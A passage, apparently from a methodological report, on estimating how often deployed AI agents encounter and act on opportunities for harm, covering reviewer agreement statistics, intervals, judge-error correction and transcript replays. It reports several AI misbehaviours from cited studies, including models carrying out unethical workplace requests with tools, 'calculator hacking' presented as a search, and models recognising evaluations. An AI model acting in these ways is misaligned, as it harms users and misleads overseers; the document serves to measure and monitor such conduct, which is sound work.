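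Reviewers need an "unable to tell" label for episodes they can't decide, with a note on whether a fact is missing or the codebook is unclear. The company can't drop these episodes, because each sampled episode stands for others. Eight undecided episodes among the 800 low-score reviews would represent 9,000 episodes in the month, so each is worth an hour's search for the missing fact. Benchmarks can drop such cases. *AURA-Eval* dropped 8 of 251 items, half because the user's request was ambiguous, and *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, also discards some problem runs instead of forcing a label.

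Reviewers' standards can also drift over a month. To detect this, the company can slip 40 episodes from the first week back into the queue in the last week. If seven labels change from "no" to "yes" and none change the other way, the reviewers have probably loosened their standard, since seven random changes would all go in the same direction only 1 time in 64.

### Measuring agreement

Consider two reviewers who both read 10,000 episodes, of which 100 contain an opportunity. Each reviewer has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and their errors are independent. They will both say yes to about 64 episodes, disagree on about 131, and both say no to the other 9,805. Five measures summarise these counts:

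- Raw agreement is the share of episodes that both reviewers label the same way, here 98.7%.
- Cohen's kappa is (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is what two reviewers would reach if each handed out "yes" labels at random at their own usual rate. Each says yes 1.295% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.01295² + 0.98705², or 97.4%, and kappa is 0.49.
- Agreement on positives is twice the number of episodes that both mark yes, divided by the total number of yes labels from both reviewers. Here it is 50%.
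- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), with chance calculated from all the labels pooled together. It allows any number of reviewers and missing labels. Here it is 0.49, like kappa.
- Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of yes labels. That is only 2.6% here, so AC1 is 0.99.

Now give the same reviewers a set in which half of the episodes contain an opportunity:

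| Measure | 1% contain an opportunity | 50% contain an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.7% | 83.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on positives | 50% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

Raw agreement falls by 15 points while kappa rises, although the reviewers are as accurate as before. When opportunities are rare, nearly all the agreement is on episodes without one, and chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In real data from *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), one rare type of failure had 99% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.54.

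*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the paradox, recommends AC1 when one answer dominates, because it is less sensitive to prevalence. But AC1 can be high even when the labels are worthless. If two reviewers each marked a random 1% of episodes without reading anything, their raw agreement would be 98% and their AC1 would be 0.98, but their kappa would be 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 replaces kappa's underlying model instead of repairing it. A team that reports AC1 should not describe it with the usual verbal scale for kappa, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

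The low kappa at 1% prevalence also reflects real disagreement. Half the time, when one reviewer finds an opportunity, the other does not confirm it. Kappa measures how dependable the labels are in that set of episodes, which depends on the prevalence as well as on the reviewers' skill.

This is why the company should measure agreement separately in each stratum. If 60%, 5% and 0.25% of the episodes in its strata really contain an opportunity, the same two reviewers would produce these figures:

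| Stratum | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on positives | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80.4% | 0.61 | 80% | 0.61 |
| Unflagged, raised score | 97.5% | 0.70 | 72% | 0.97 |
| Unflagged, low score | 98.9% | 0.23 | 23% | 0.99 |

Pooling the strata in the proportions of the company's 2,000 reviews would give a kappa of 0.74. This is higher than in any single stratum because the pool combines a stratum where opportunities for harm are common with many transcripts that clearly contain none. Weighting the strata by their share of the month's traffic would give a kappa of 0.53.

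The most useful figures to publish are the counts for each stratum before adjudication: how many episodes both reviewers marked yes, how many they split on, and how many both marked no. Readers can calculate any of the agreement measures from those. For the flagged and raised-score strata, the company should report agreement on positives and kappa alongside the share of yes labels. It can't learn much from second readings in the low-score stratum, because 100 random episodes there will usually include no opportunities for harm, so it needs transcripts with known answers to test its reviewers on that stratum.

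### Agreement on agent transcripts in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies had two or more people label the same agent runs. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether computer-use agents plan safely, and *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests how agents use tools on harmful and harmless versions of a task. *LocalLSTC* (2026) and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examine agents that fail at computer tasks, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers finding the step where a long run went wrong.

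| Study | What people judged | Sample | Raw agreement | Allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Run safe or unsafe | 216 runs, 2 people | 97.2% | – |
| *AgentBoundary* | Tool misuse | 100 task families, 4 people | 98.6% | – |
| *AURA-Eval* | Action safe or unsafe | 84 actions, 3 people each | 88.9% | alpha 0.76 |
| Tang and colleagues | Action safe, unsafe or no use | 158 actions, 2 people | 86.1% | kappa 0.78 |
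| *LocalLSTC* | Any control failure | 185 runs, 2 people | 87.6% | kappa 0.75 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Task completed or not | 30% of runs from 3 agents, 2 people | 89.2%–98.6% | kappa 0.77–0.88 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Step with the critical error | 86 coding runs, 3 people | – | kappa 0.67 |

People agree fairly well on whether an agent did something unsafe. An expert panel in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82 when marking harmful steps in agents' work. Agreement drops when the question requires more interpretation. In *AURA-Eval*, alpha was 0.51 for how clearly an agent recognised a risk in its reasoning. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators reviewed 50 unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed.

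Some of these figures can overstate how reliably reviewers agree. *TRAJDEBUG* started with 110 coding runs but calculated agreement only on the 86 where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. The 98.6% for tool misuse is not corrected for chance, so if misuse was rare, annotators who never looked for it could have agreed nearly as often. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. Tang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.75 on 40 borderline actions, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.91.

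An opportunity review is probably harder than most of these tasks because the reviewer has to decide what an agent could have done, often in a transcript where it did nothing wrong. The benchmarks also contain far more unsafe runs than ordinary traffic does, so the company shouldn't assume its own reviewers will reach a kappa of 0.75.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Agreement can be high because reviewers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of two reviewers with 80% recall at 1% prevalence, suppose both miss the same 20% of opportunities, perhaps because the codebook never mentions passwords stored in system settings. Kappa then rises from 0.49 to 0.61 and agreement on positives from 50% to 62%, although neither reviewer is more accurate. The second reading is also less useful. Of every 20 opportunities the first reviewer misses, an independent second reviewer would find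 16, while one who misses the same opportunities would find none.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a human with a software background and several models read the same 40 real agent runs and marked the step with the decisive mistake. The human agreed most often with Claude Opus 5.5, choosing the same step in 15 of 30 runs. The researchers then compared the human's labels with the agent's measured chance of success at each step. Only 2 of 23 labels fell in the interval where the run was lost, and 10 came after the point of no return. The models' labels had the same problem. Readers tend to notice the step where a failure becomes visible, so adding a second or third reader would not have fixed this.

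Agreement also depends on what the reviewers see. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, kappa was 0.62 for labels based on the transcript alone, 0.77 with the transcript and a set of signals about the conversation, and 0.84 with the signals alone. A short summary may raise agreement by leaving out details that reviewers would have disagreed about.

To detect blind spots that its reviewers share, the company needs evidence beyond their reading of the transcripts. It could have an engineer reproduce a few dozen sampled episodes in an isolated copy of the system and test whether the single tool call that a reviewer wrote down would have worked. The engineer should also try some of the "no" episodes, because reviewers with the same blind spot would all answer "no" when they missed an opportunity for harm.

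### Rare opportunities are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Experience doesn't prevent the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

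Lapses of attention may be the main reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked when their minds wandered. These experiments all involve searching images, and a reviewer who spends half an hour on a transcript is doing a different task, so the effect may not be the same size. But the targets are similarly rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%, and in the company's low-score stratum it is about 0.25%.

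The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

The company's sampling plan provides some enrichment, meaning a higher share of opportunities in the reading queue than in the traffic. Reviewers would find one opportunity in 400 transcripts if they read low-score episodes as a separate batch, but about one in five if the company shuffles the three strata together. Under Neyman allocation, the shuffled rate would be one in 17, which is another reason to keep some extra flagged episodes in the sample. Shuffling also hides which stratum an episode came from. But enrichment might make reviewers too quick to label an episode an opportunity, so the second reading of low-score finds is still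 necessary.

The company can add seeds, which are transcripts with a known opportunity, to the queue without telling the reviewers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies this kind of remedy in image search. Seeds also let the company measure the reviewers' recall directly. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeds, their recall on such cases is 80%, with an interval from 66% to 90%. The seeds should look like ordinary low-score episodes, and the company has to remove them before it estimates the opportunity rate. The company can take seeds from opportunities that the flagger missed in earlier months, but these seeds can't reveal a blind spot that every earlier reviewer shared.

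### Anchoring on a model's label

Reviewers who see a model's answer first tend to shift their own answers towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this anchoring among crowdworkers who were given suggested labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. It leaves open whether experts would be less affected. Anchoring would make the company's flagger look more accurate than it is, because reviewers who saw its scores would confirm more of its false flags and overlook more of its misses.

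In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), a human annotator checked a model's labels of agent responses. When the annotator could see the model's label, the two agreed on all 30 responses, a kappa of 1. When the label was hidden, kappa was 0.85 on 32 other responses. Anchoring on the visible label may explain only part of this gap, or none of it, because the second set included a rare and harder category that the first lacked.

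Anchoring also makes agreement between reviewers weaker evidence of reliability. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators reviewed 1,184 failed coding runs and reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, so some of their agreement may come from parts of the draft that neither changed. For the same reason, Sanko and Tian did not treat their agreement with labels a model had proposed as evidence of reliability.

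Models catch some things that people overlook, so reviewers lose useful information if they never see the model's label. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, annotators record their own judgment before they see the model's. This keeps most of the benefit of the model's label and most of the independence of the human one. The company's reviewers could do the same, with the software locking the first label and sending any disagreement to the adjudicator.

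### A language model as the second reader

Second readings by people take a lot of time. *OSReward* needed roughly 800 hours for its three-way labelling and the checks that followed. A model could reread all 2,000 of the company's transcripts with little human effort.

*Conduct Under Pressure* sensibly tests whether a model is good enough by leaving out one human at a time and checking whether the model agrees with the remaining humans better than the left-out human does. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of a similar standard on the 185 runs in *LocalLSTC*. Its kappa was about 0.63 with each of the two annotators, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.75.

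Models match human labels more often on clear cases. *AURA-Eval* compared a panel of five models with the human labels on 84 actions. When all five agreed, they matched the humans on 37 of 38 actions, but when they were split, the majority matched on only 29 of 46. The company could therefore use a unanimous panel in place of the second reader and send the split cases to people. People would still need to read a random sample of the unanimous cases, since five models can all make the same mistake as easily as two humans can.

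Trofimov and Novikov's recovery study had too few human readers to check its labels fully. Two language models independently labelled all 200 episodes and agreed in 169 of them on whether the agent had done harm, a kappa of 0.63. The researchers used the database to help settle the other 31. One author then labelled 60 episodes without seeing the models' answers and matched the models on 59. All 60 came from episodes where the models had agreed on every label, so this blind check didn't test the disputed ones. Only one person did the check, so the models' agreement also can't be compared with agreement between people.

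The same study also ran a small pilot to test a way to prevent duplicate actions, and the labels in that pilot are even weaker. A single model produced them, and a second model agreed on 11 of the 16 cases it relabelled (69%, interval 41% to 89%).

It is safer to use a model as an additional reader. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers decisions about when an AI system should warn or refuse, two people labelled 27,819 cases and agreed on 23,787. An independent model gave a different assessment in 932 of the agreed cases, and those went to adjudication along with the cases where the two people disagreed. This can expose some shared mistakes that comparing the two people's labels would miss.

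The company should choose an additional reader from a different developer than the flagger's, and the adjudicator shouldn't know which label came from the model. The company should also report the model's agreement with people separately from agreement between people, as *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) does. That study describes the agreement between its main annotator and a language model as auxiliary evidence. A second person also labeled 150 failures, among other records, without seeing earlier labels.

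## From reviewed transcripts to a prevalence estimate and its interval

The company's 2,000 reviews produced a stratified estimate of 12,750 episodes with an opportunity to do harm, or 1.275% of the month's episodes, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval runs from 0.92% to 1.63%, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because normally distributed estimates fall that close to the truth 95% of the time. This interval is unreliable because 79% of the variance comes from a stratum where reviewers found only two cases, and counts that small do not follow a normal distribution. It is also valid only if reviewers made no mistakes and episodes from the same user are no more alike than episodes from different users.

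### Two finds in 800 reviews

For the low-score stratum alone, the normal formula gives −0.10% to 0.60%, or −860 to 5,400 episodes. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so when a sample happens to contain few opportunities, the estimate is too low and also looks more precise than it is. If reviewers had found no opportunities in this stratum, the interval for the whole month would have been 0.89% to 1.21%, entirely below 1.275%. If the true rates match the company's estimates, the normal interval would contain the month's true rate only about 88% of the time instead of 95%, and nearly all the intervals that missed it would be too low.

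The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gave the low-score stratum its range of 270 to 8,100 episodes. Its lower limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of two or more finds in 800, and its upper limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. The Wilson interval still uses the normal distribution but calculates a separate standard error for each candidate rate. It includes every candidate rate that differs from the observed rate by no more than 1.96 times the standard error for that candidate.

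| Method | 2 finds in 800 | 0 finds in 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.10% to 0.60% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.07% to 0.91% | 0% to 0.48% |
| Exact | 0.03% to 0.90% | 0% to 0.46% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, but less than 95% of the time for some rates.

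When reviewers find no cases, the rule of three gives 3 divided by the number of reviews as an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding nothing in 800 reviews would give an upper limit of 0.375%, or about 3,400 episodes. This is lower than the limits in the table because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

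### Detection limits in OpenAI's studies

Even very large samples can miss rare behaviours. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and a model judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. One case in 100,000 is a measured rate of 0.001%, but a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

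The limit rises if it takes more than one case for anyone to notice the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds with a rate above 0.00286%. The rule of three alone would have given a limit of 0.0004%, about a seventh as much.

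### Combining the strata

The company needs one interval for the month. Adding up the lower limits of its three exact intervals, and then the upper limits, gives 0.89% to 2.08%. This is too wide, because three independent samples are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction at once. A better method, known as the method of variance estimates recovery, combines the distances from each estimate to its limits as if they were standard errors. It squares the distances on each side, adds them and takes the square root:

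| Stratum | Estimate | Distance to lower limit | Distance to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged, raised score | 4,500 | 1,440 | 1,850 |
| Unflagged, low score | 2,250 | 1,980 | 5,850 |
| All | 12,750 | 2,480 | 6,150 |

The interval is now about 10,300 to 18,900 episodes, or 1.03% to 1.89%. The Wilson interval is almost the same, at 1.06% to 1.90%. Both extend much further above the estimate than below it, which the normal interval doesn't show because it is symmetric.

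The formula also has to match how the company chose its sample. When Liu and colleagues pooled pilot labels with later ones in their question-answering tests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers make the same two kinds of mistake as the flagger, so the share of episodes they mark follows the same formula, with their own recall and false positive rate:

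share marked = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was developed for medical screening tests:

true rate = (share marked − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose the company's reviewers have a recall of 90%. The result depends heavily on whether they also have a false positive rate of 0.2%:

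| Stratum | As marked | 0.2% false positives | No false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 6,660 | 6,670 |
| Unflagged, raised score | 4,500 | 4,810 | 5,000 |
| Unflagged, low score | 2,250 | 500 | 2,500 |
| All | 12,750 | 11,970 | 14,170 |
| Rate | 1.28% | 1.20% | 1.42% |

If reviewers have a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the estimate for the low-score stratum falls from 2,250 episodes to about 500. Reviewers marked two of the 800 episodes they read from that stratum, and at that rate they would mark 1.6 by mistake on average.

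Dobi and colleagues explain why false positives matter more than missed cases when the true rate is low. The measured rate's relative error is the false positive rate divided by the true rate, minus a nearly constant amount for missed cases. A recall of 90% can lower the measured rate by at most 10%, however rare the cases are, but the relative effect of false positives grows as cases become rarer. With the company's error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 2%, so reviewers would overstate the rate in strata below that and understate it in strata above it.

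A false positive rate of 0.2% is plausible for trained people. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviewers with a majority vote of three on posts with expert labels, and the vote's false positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. The single reviewers must therefore have had false positive rates of at least 1.9% and 1.3% on those posts, which may have been harder than ordinary traffic. The company's reviewers must have a lower rate on low-score episodes, because a rate of 1.9% would have produced about 15 false finds there, and they made only two finds in total.

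The second reading of the two positives found in the low-score stratum gives better evidence than an assumed false-positive rate. If both are real, the column with no false positives is nearly right, because a 0.2% false-positive rate in the other two strata would add fewer than 200 episodes. If neither is real, the estimate for the low-score stratum drops to zero, and the rule of three gives its upper limit.

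#### Uncertainty in the error rates

The company has to estimate the error rates from samples too, and their uncertainty widens the interval. When the samples are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[variance of share marked + (true rate)² × variance of recall + (1 − true rate)² × variance of false positive rate] / (recall − false positive rate)²

Because the true rate is small, uncertainty about the false positive rate carries over almost fully to the corrected rate, and uncertainty about recall matters little. Suppose the company estimates recall from 50 planted opportunities and reviewers catch 45. It estimates the false positive rate from 1,000 episodes known to be harmless (negatives), and reviewers mark two of them. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 0.26 points, with sampling contributing 59% of the variance, the false positive rate 36%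 and recall 5%. Reducing the standard error of the false positive rate to 0.05 points would take about 8,000 negatives. Pinterest faces the same problem, so it devotes most of its validation budget to negatives. It reports the uncorrected rate unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the measured bias gets close to the smallest change it wants to detect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for computing an interval that includes uncertainty in a judge's error rates. The method adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a small sample can't make the judge look perfect. This works well for benchmarks where many answers are right and many are wrong. But it would turn the company's two false positives in 1,000 into three in 1,002, or 0.3%, which is more than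 the entire marked rate in the low-score stratum.

The cases used to measure error rates should also resemble the cases whose count is being corrected. Flagged episodes contain many near misses, so reviewers probably make more false positives there. Applying that error rate to the low-score stratum could produce a negative estimate of the number of opportunities. Dobi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by drawing their validation cases with the same known probabilities as the main sample.

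### Episodes from the same user

The calculations so far treat the reviewed episodes as independent, but one user's episodes often involve the same permissions, files and habits. If each user contributes m reviewed episodes and the correlation between two episodes from the same user is ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the company's 2,000 reviews cover 400 users with five episodes each, and the correlation between episodes from the same user is 0.1. If one of a user's episodes contains an opportunity, each of the others has about an 11% chance of containing one, compared with 1.3% for an episode drawn at random. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the interval becomes 18% wider, and the 2,000 reviews give about as much precision as 1,430 independent ones.

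When groups differ in size, m should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of reviews. The average group size may not show that one user dominates, as with the user behind almost half of Transluce's severe evasion cases. If one user supplied 200 of the 2,000 reviews and every other user supplied one, the average would be only 1.1 episodes per user, but m would be about 21 and the variance would triple.

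Clustering can affect the width of the interval more than the number of trials does. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models would use tools to carry out unethical workplace requests. In one comparison covering about 2,700 trials, the models took harmful action 9.92% of the time. Treating the trials as independent would give an interval of about 8.8% to 11.0%. The published interval, which allows for clustering by model, is 4.62% to 16.32%.

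The company can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling users, a form of the bootstrap. It draws users at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, and includes all of a user's reviewed episodes each time that user is drawn. It then recalculates each stratum's rate, weights the rates by the known stratum sizes and records the combined estimate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Resampling individual episodes instead would ignore the correlation between episodes from the same user and make the interval too narrow.

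A bootstrap can only reuse cases that are in the sample. If reviewers found no low-score opportunities, every repetition would give zero for that stratum, so the company would still need an exact limit there. With only two finds, it is safer to use the exact limits and widen them by the design effect. The company's interval then develops as follows:

| Sources of uncertainty included | Estimate | 95% interval |
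|---|---|---|
| Sampling, normal formula | 1.28% | 0.92% to 1.63% |
| Sampling, exact limits | 1.28% | 1.03% to 1.89% |
| Also clustering by user | 1.28% | 0.98% to 2.00% |
| Also 90% recall, measured on 50 planted cases | 1.42% | 1.07% to 2.24% |

The last row assumes that checks have removed the false positives. If they have, the company could report that about 1.4% of its recorded episodes contained an opportunity, with an interval from 1.1% to 2.2%.

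### Adding the flagger's labels to the estimate

The flagger has labelled all million episodes, and people have labelled 2,000. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by starting from the model's average and using the human labels to correct its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

estimate = average model label over all episodes + average of (human label − model label) over the reviewed episodes

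Suppose the company had reviewed a simple random sample of 2,000 episodes and found 24 opportunities, or 1.2%. The flagger flags 1% of the month's episodes, but it flagged only 16 in this sample, or 0.8%. The estimate is 1% + (1.2% − 0.8%) = 1.4%. This is higher than the 1.2% from human review because the sample happened to contain too few flagged episodes, which are the most likely to contain an opportunity.

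The estimate is unbiased even if the flagger is poor, because the second term removes the flagger's average error. But a poor flagger can make the estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone. With the company's flagger, the standard error would be 0.23 points, compared with 0.25 for the human labels alone. If the flagger had caught the same 6,000 opportunities but raised 30,000 flags instead of 10,000, the standard error would be 0.39 points.

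*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (share flagged in the month − share flagged in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original formula, and a λ of 0 ignores the flagger. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ for the company's flagger is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 0.21 points. The best λ for the flagger with 30,000 flags is about 0.2, which gives a standard error of 0.24 points. Choosing λ from the same human labels used for the estimate adds some noise, which can matter when there are few labels.

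However, the stratified plan already has a standard error of 0.18 points, because the company used the scores to choose the sample. Applying the formula within each stratum would help only if the scores also separated more likely from less likely episodes inside it. In their main tests on preference data, Liu and colleagues divided items into ten score bands and found that the best correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling from score strata and a weighted average of the human labels. The prediction-powered formula is more useful when a company has already drawn a simple random sample, or when its strata are very broad.

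A company could also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the flagger's count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues defend the correction because it remains unbiased when the share of positives differs between the human-labelled cases and the traffic, as long as the model's error rates are the same in both. That could let a company reuse last month's labels. But a flagger's recall can change with the agent and the task, so a fresh random sample is safer.

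### Lumen-bench's correction

Bonás and colleagues used a small set of human labels to correct a model judge in much the same way. In 16,822 of their trials, a model responded to an unethical request with a tool call that had real content. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 94.76% of these responses harmful. One of the researchers then labelled 83 Portuguese responses without knowing which model had produced them:

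| Judge's label | Share of responses | Human labels | Harmful according to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 86.19% | 24 | 21 |
| Harmful, despite an objection in the text | 8.57% | 21 | 17 |
| Defensive, such as a report to compliance | 4.07% | 25 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1.17% | 13 | 2 |

Multiplying each row's share by its human rate and adding the results gives a corrected harmful share of 82.53%, with a 95% interval from 69.39% to 92.90%. The judge's own figure is outside that interval. Most of the correction comes from three responses in the first row that the human did not consider harmful. Each stands for about 600 others, so the interval is wide even though the judge labelled all 16,822 responses.

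The interval comes from resampling the human labels within each row, so it covers only the uncertainty from having few labels. It assumes that one person's judgments are correct and that the judge makes the same errors in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi as in Portuguese. Bonás and colleagues therefore call the corrected figures sensitivity estimates rather than bounds.

### Comparing months and models

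If next month's estimate is 1.6%, the rise of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. The variance of a difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so with a standard error of 0.18 points in each month, the difference has a standard error of 0.25 points. Using the formula from Dobi and colleagues, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.7 points, which is more than half of its current rate. It should calculate an interval for the difference instead of checking whether the two monthly intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

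A false positive rate largely cancels out of a comparison between two months if it stays the same. But if new reviewers raised it from 0.2% to 0.3%, the measured rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points with no change in the agents. Having the same reviewers read a shuffled mix of both months' transcripts would reduce this risk.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because a judge may assess one model's work less accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but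 it did better with Qwen's. The tuned prediction-powered method, with human labels for each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference.

A company that replaces its agent should measure its reviewers' and flagger's errors again on the new agent's transcripts. If the old and new agents worked on the same tasks, the company should keep the two transcripts from each task together when it resamples, because some tasks are harder or riskier for both agents.

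A change after a release may also be unrelated to the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. Several months of estimates from before and after the release would be much stronger evidence than one estimate from each period.

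### Multiplying by the conditional propensity

To estimate how often agents do harm, the company has to multiply its opportunity rate by the conditional propensity, which is how often agents do harm when they have the chance. Its sample contains too few harmful actions to measure that propensity directly, and it has no transcripts for a model it has not yet released.

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues real past conversations. OpenAI samples these conversations at random to predict the overall rate of misbehaviour. The same method could estimate the conditional propensity if the replays started only from points where reviewers had found an opportunity for harm. The estimate would be the share of replays in which the new agent took the harmful action.

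Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools may change files or contact live systems. OpenAI tested using another model to simulate the tools' responses, on about 120,000 transcripts from its employees' use of Codex. The simulator had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A second model then compared real continuations with simulated ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked this extra material, the rate was 11.6%.

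Replays also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated chats as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but it recognised nearly all traditional evaluations. A propensity measured by replay is therefore more credible than one measured in an invented scenario.

The forecasts are still rough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, in either direction. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it beat that assumption in 8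 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

In Sheahan and Carroll's comparison, using public WildChat conversations instead of recent traffic raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected to agents' work than for other kinds. A company therefore needs its own agent transcripts to estimate prevalence.

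Suppose the company runs 1,000 replays from the opportunities its reviewers found, and the agent takes the harmful action in five. The propensity is 0.5%, with an exact interval of 0.16% to 1.16%. Multiplying it by the corrected opportunity rate of 1.42% gives about 71 incidents per million episodes. The company can combine the two intervals on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, with the same squared-distance method it used for the strata. This gives an interval of about 22 to 185 incidents per million. Even if the company knew the opportunity rate exactly, the interval would still be 23 to 165, so more replays would narrow it far more than more transcript reviews would.

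The starting points need the same design weights as the episodes they came from. Most of the opportunities the company found are in flagged episodes, but the two found in low-score episodes represent 18% of all opportunities, so they should supply about 180 of the 1,000 replays. Repeated runs from the same starting point form a cluster, so the exact interval is too narrow. Collecting starting points over several months would reduce this problem. The interval also leaves out any error in the simulation.

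### What to report

Fiedler proposes a checklist for studies that use model judges, and much of it applies here. A report on opportunities should state:

- the definition of an opportunity, the unit and the period, with the number of episodes in the sampling frame and an estimate of how many are missing
- the number of episodes, reviews and finds in each stratum
- the estimate, its interval and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers
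- the reviewers' error rates, the number of cases behind them and whether the estimate corrects for them
- the number of users in the sample and the largest number of reviews from any one user
- for a comparison, the interval for the difference and whether the error rates come from both months or both models
- for an incident rate, the source of the conditional propensity and the definition of opportunity behind it
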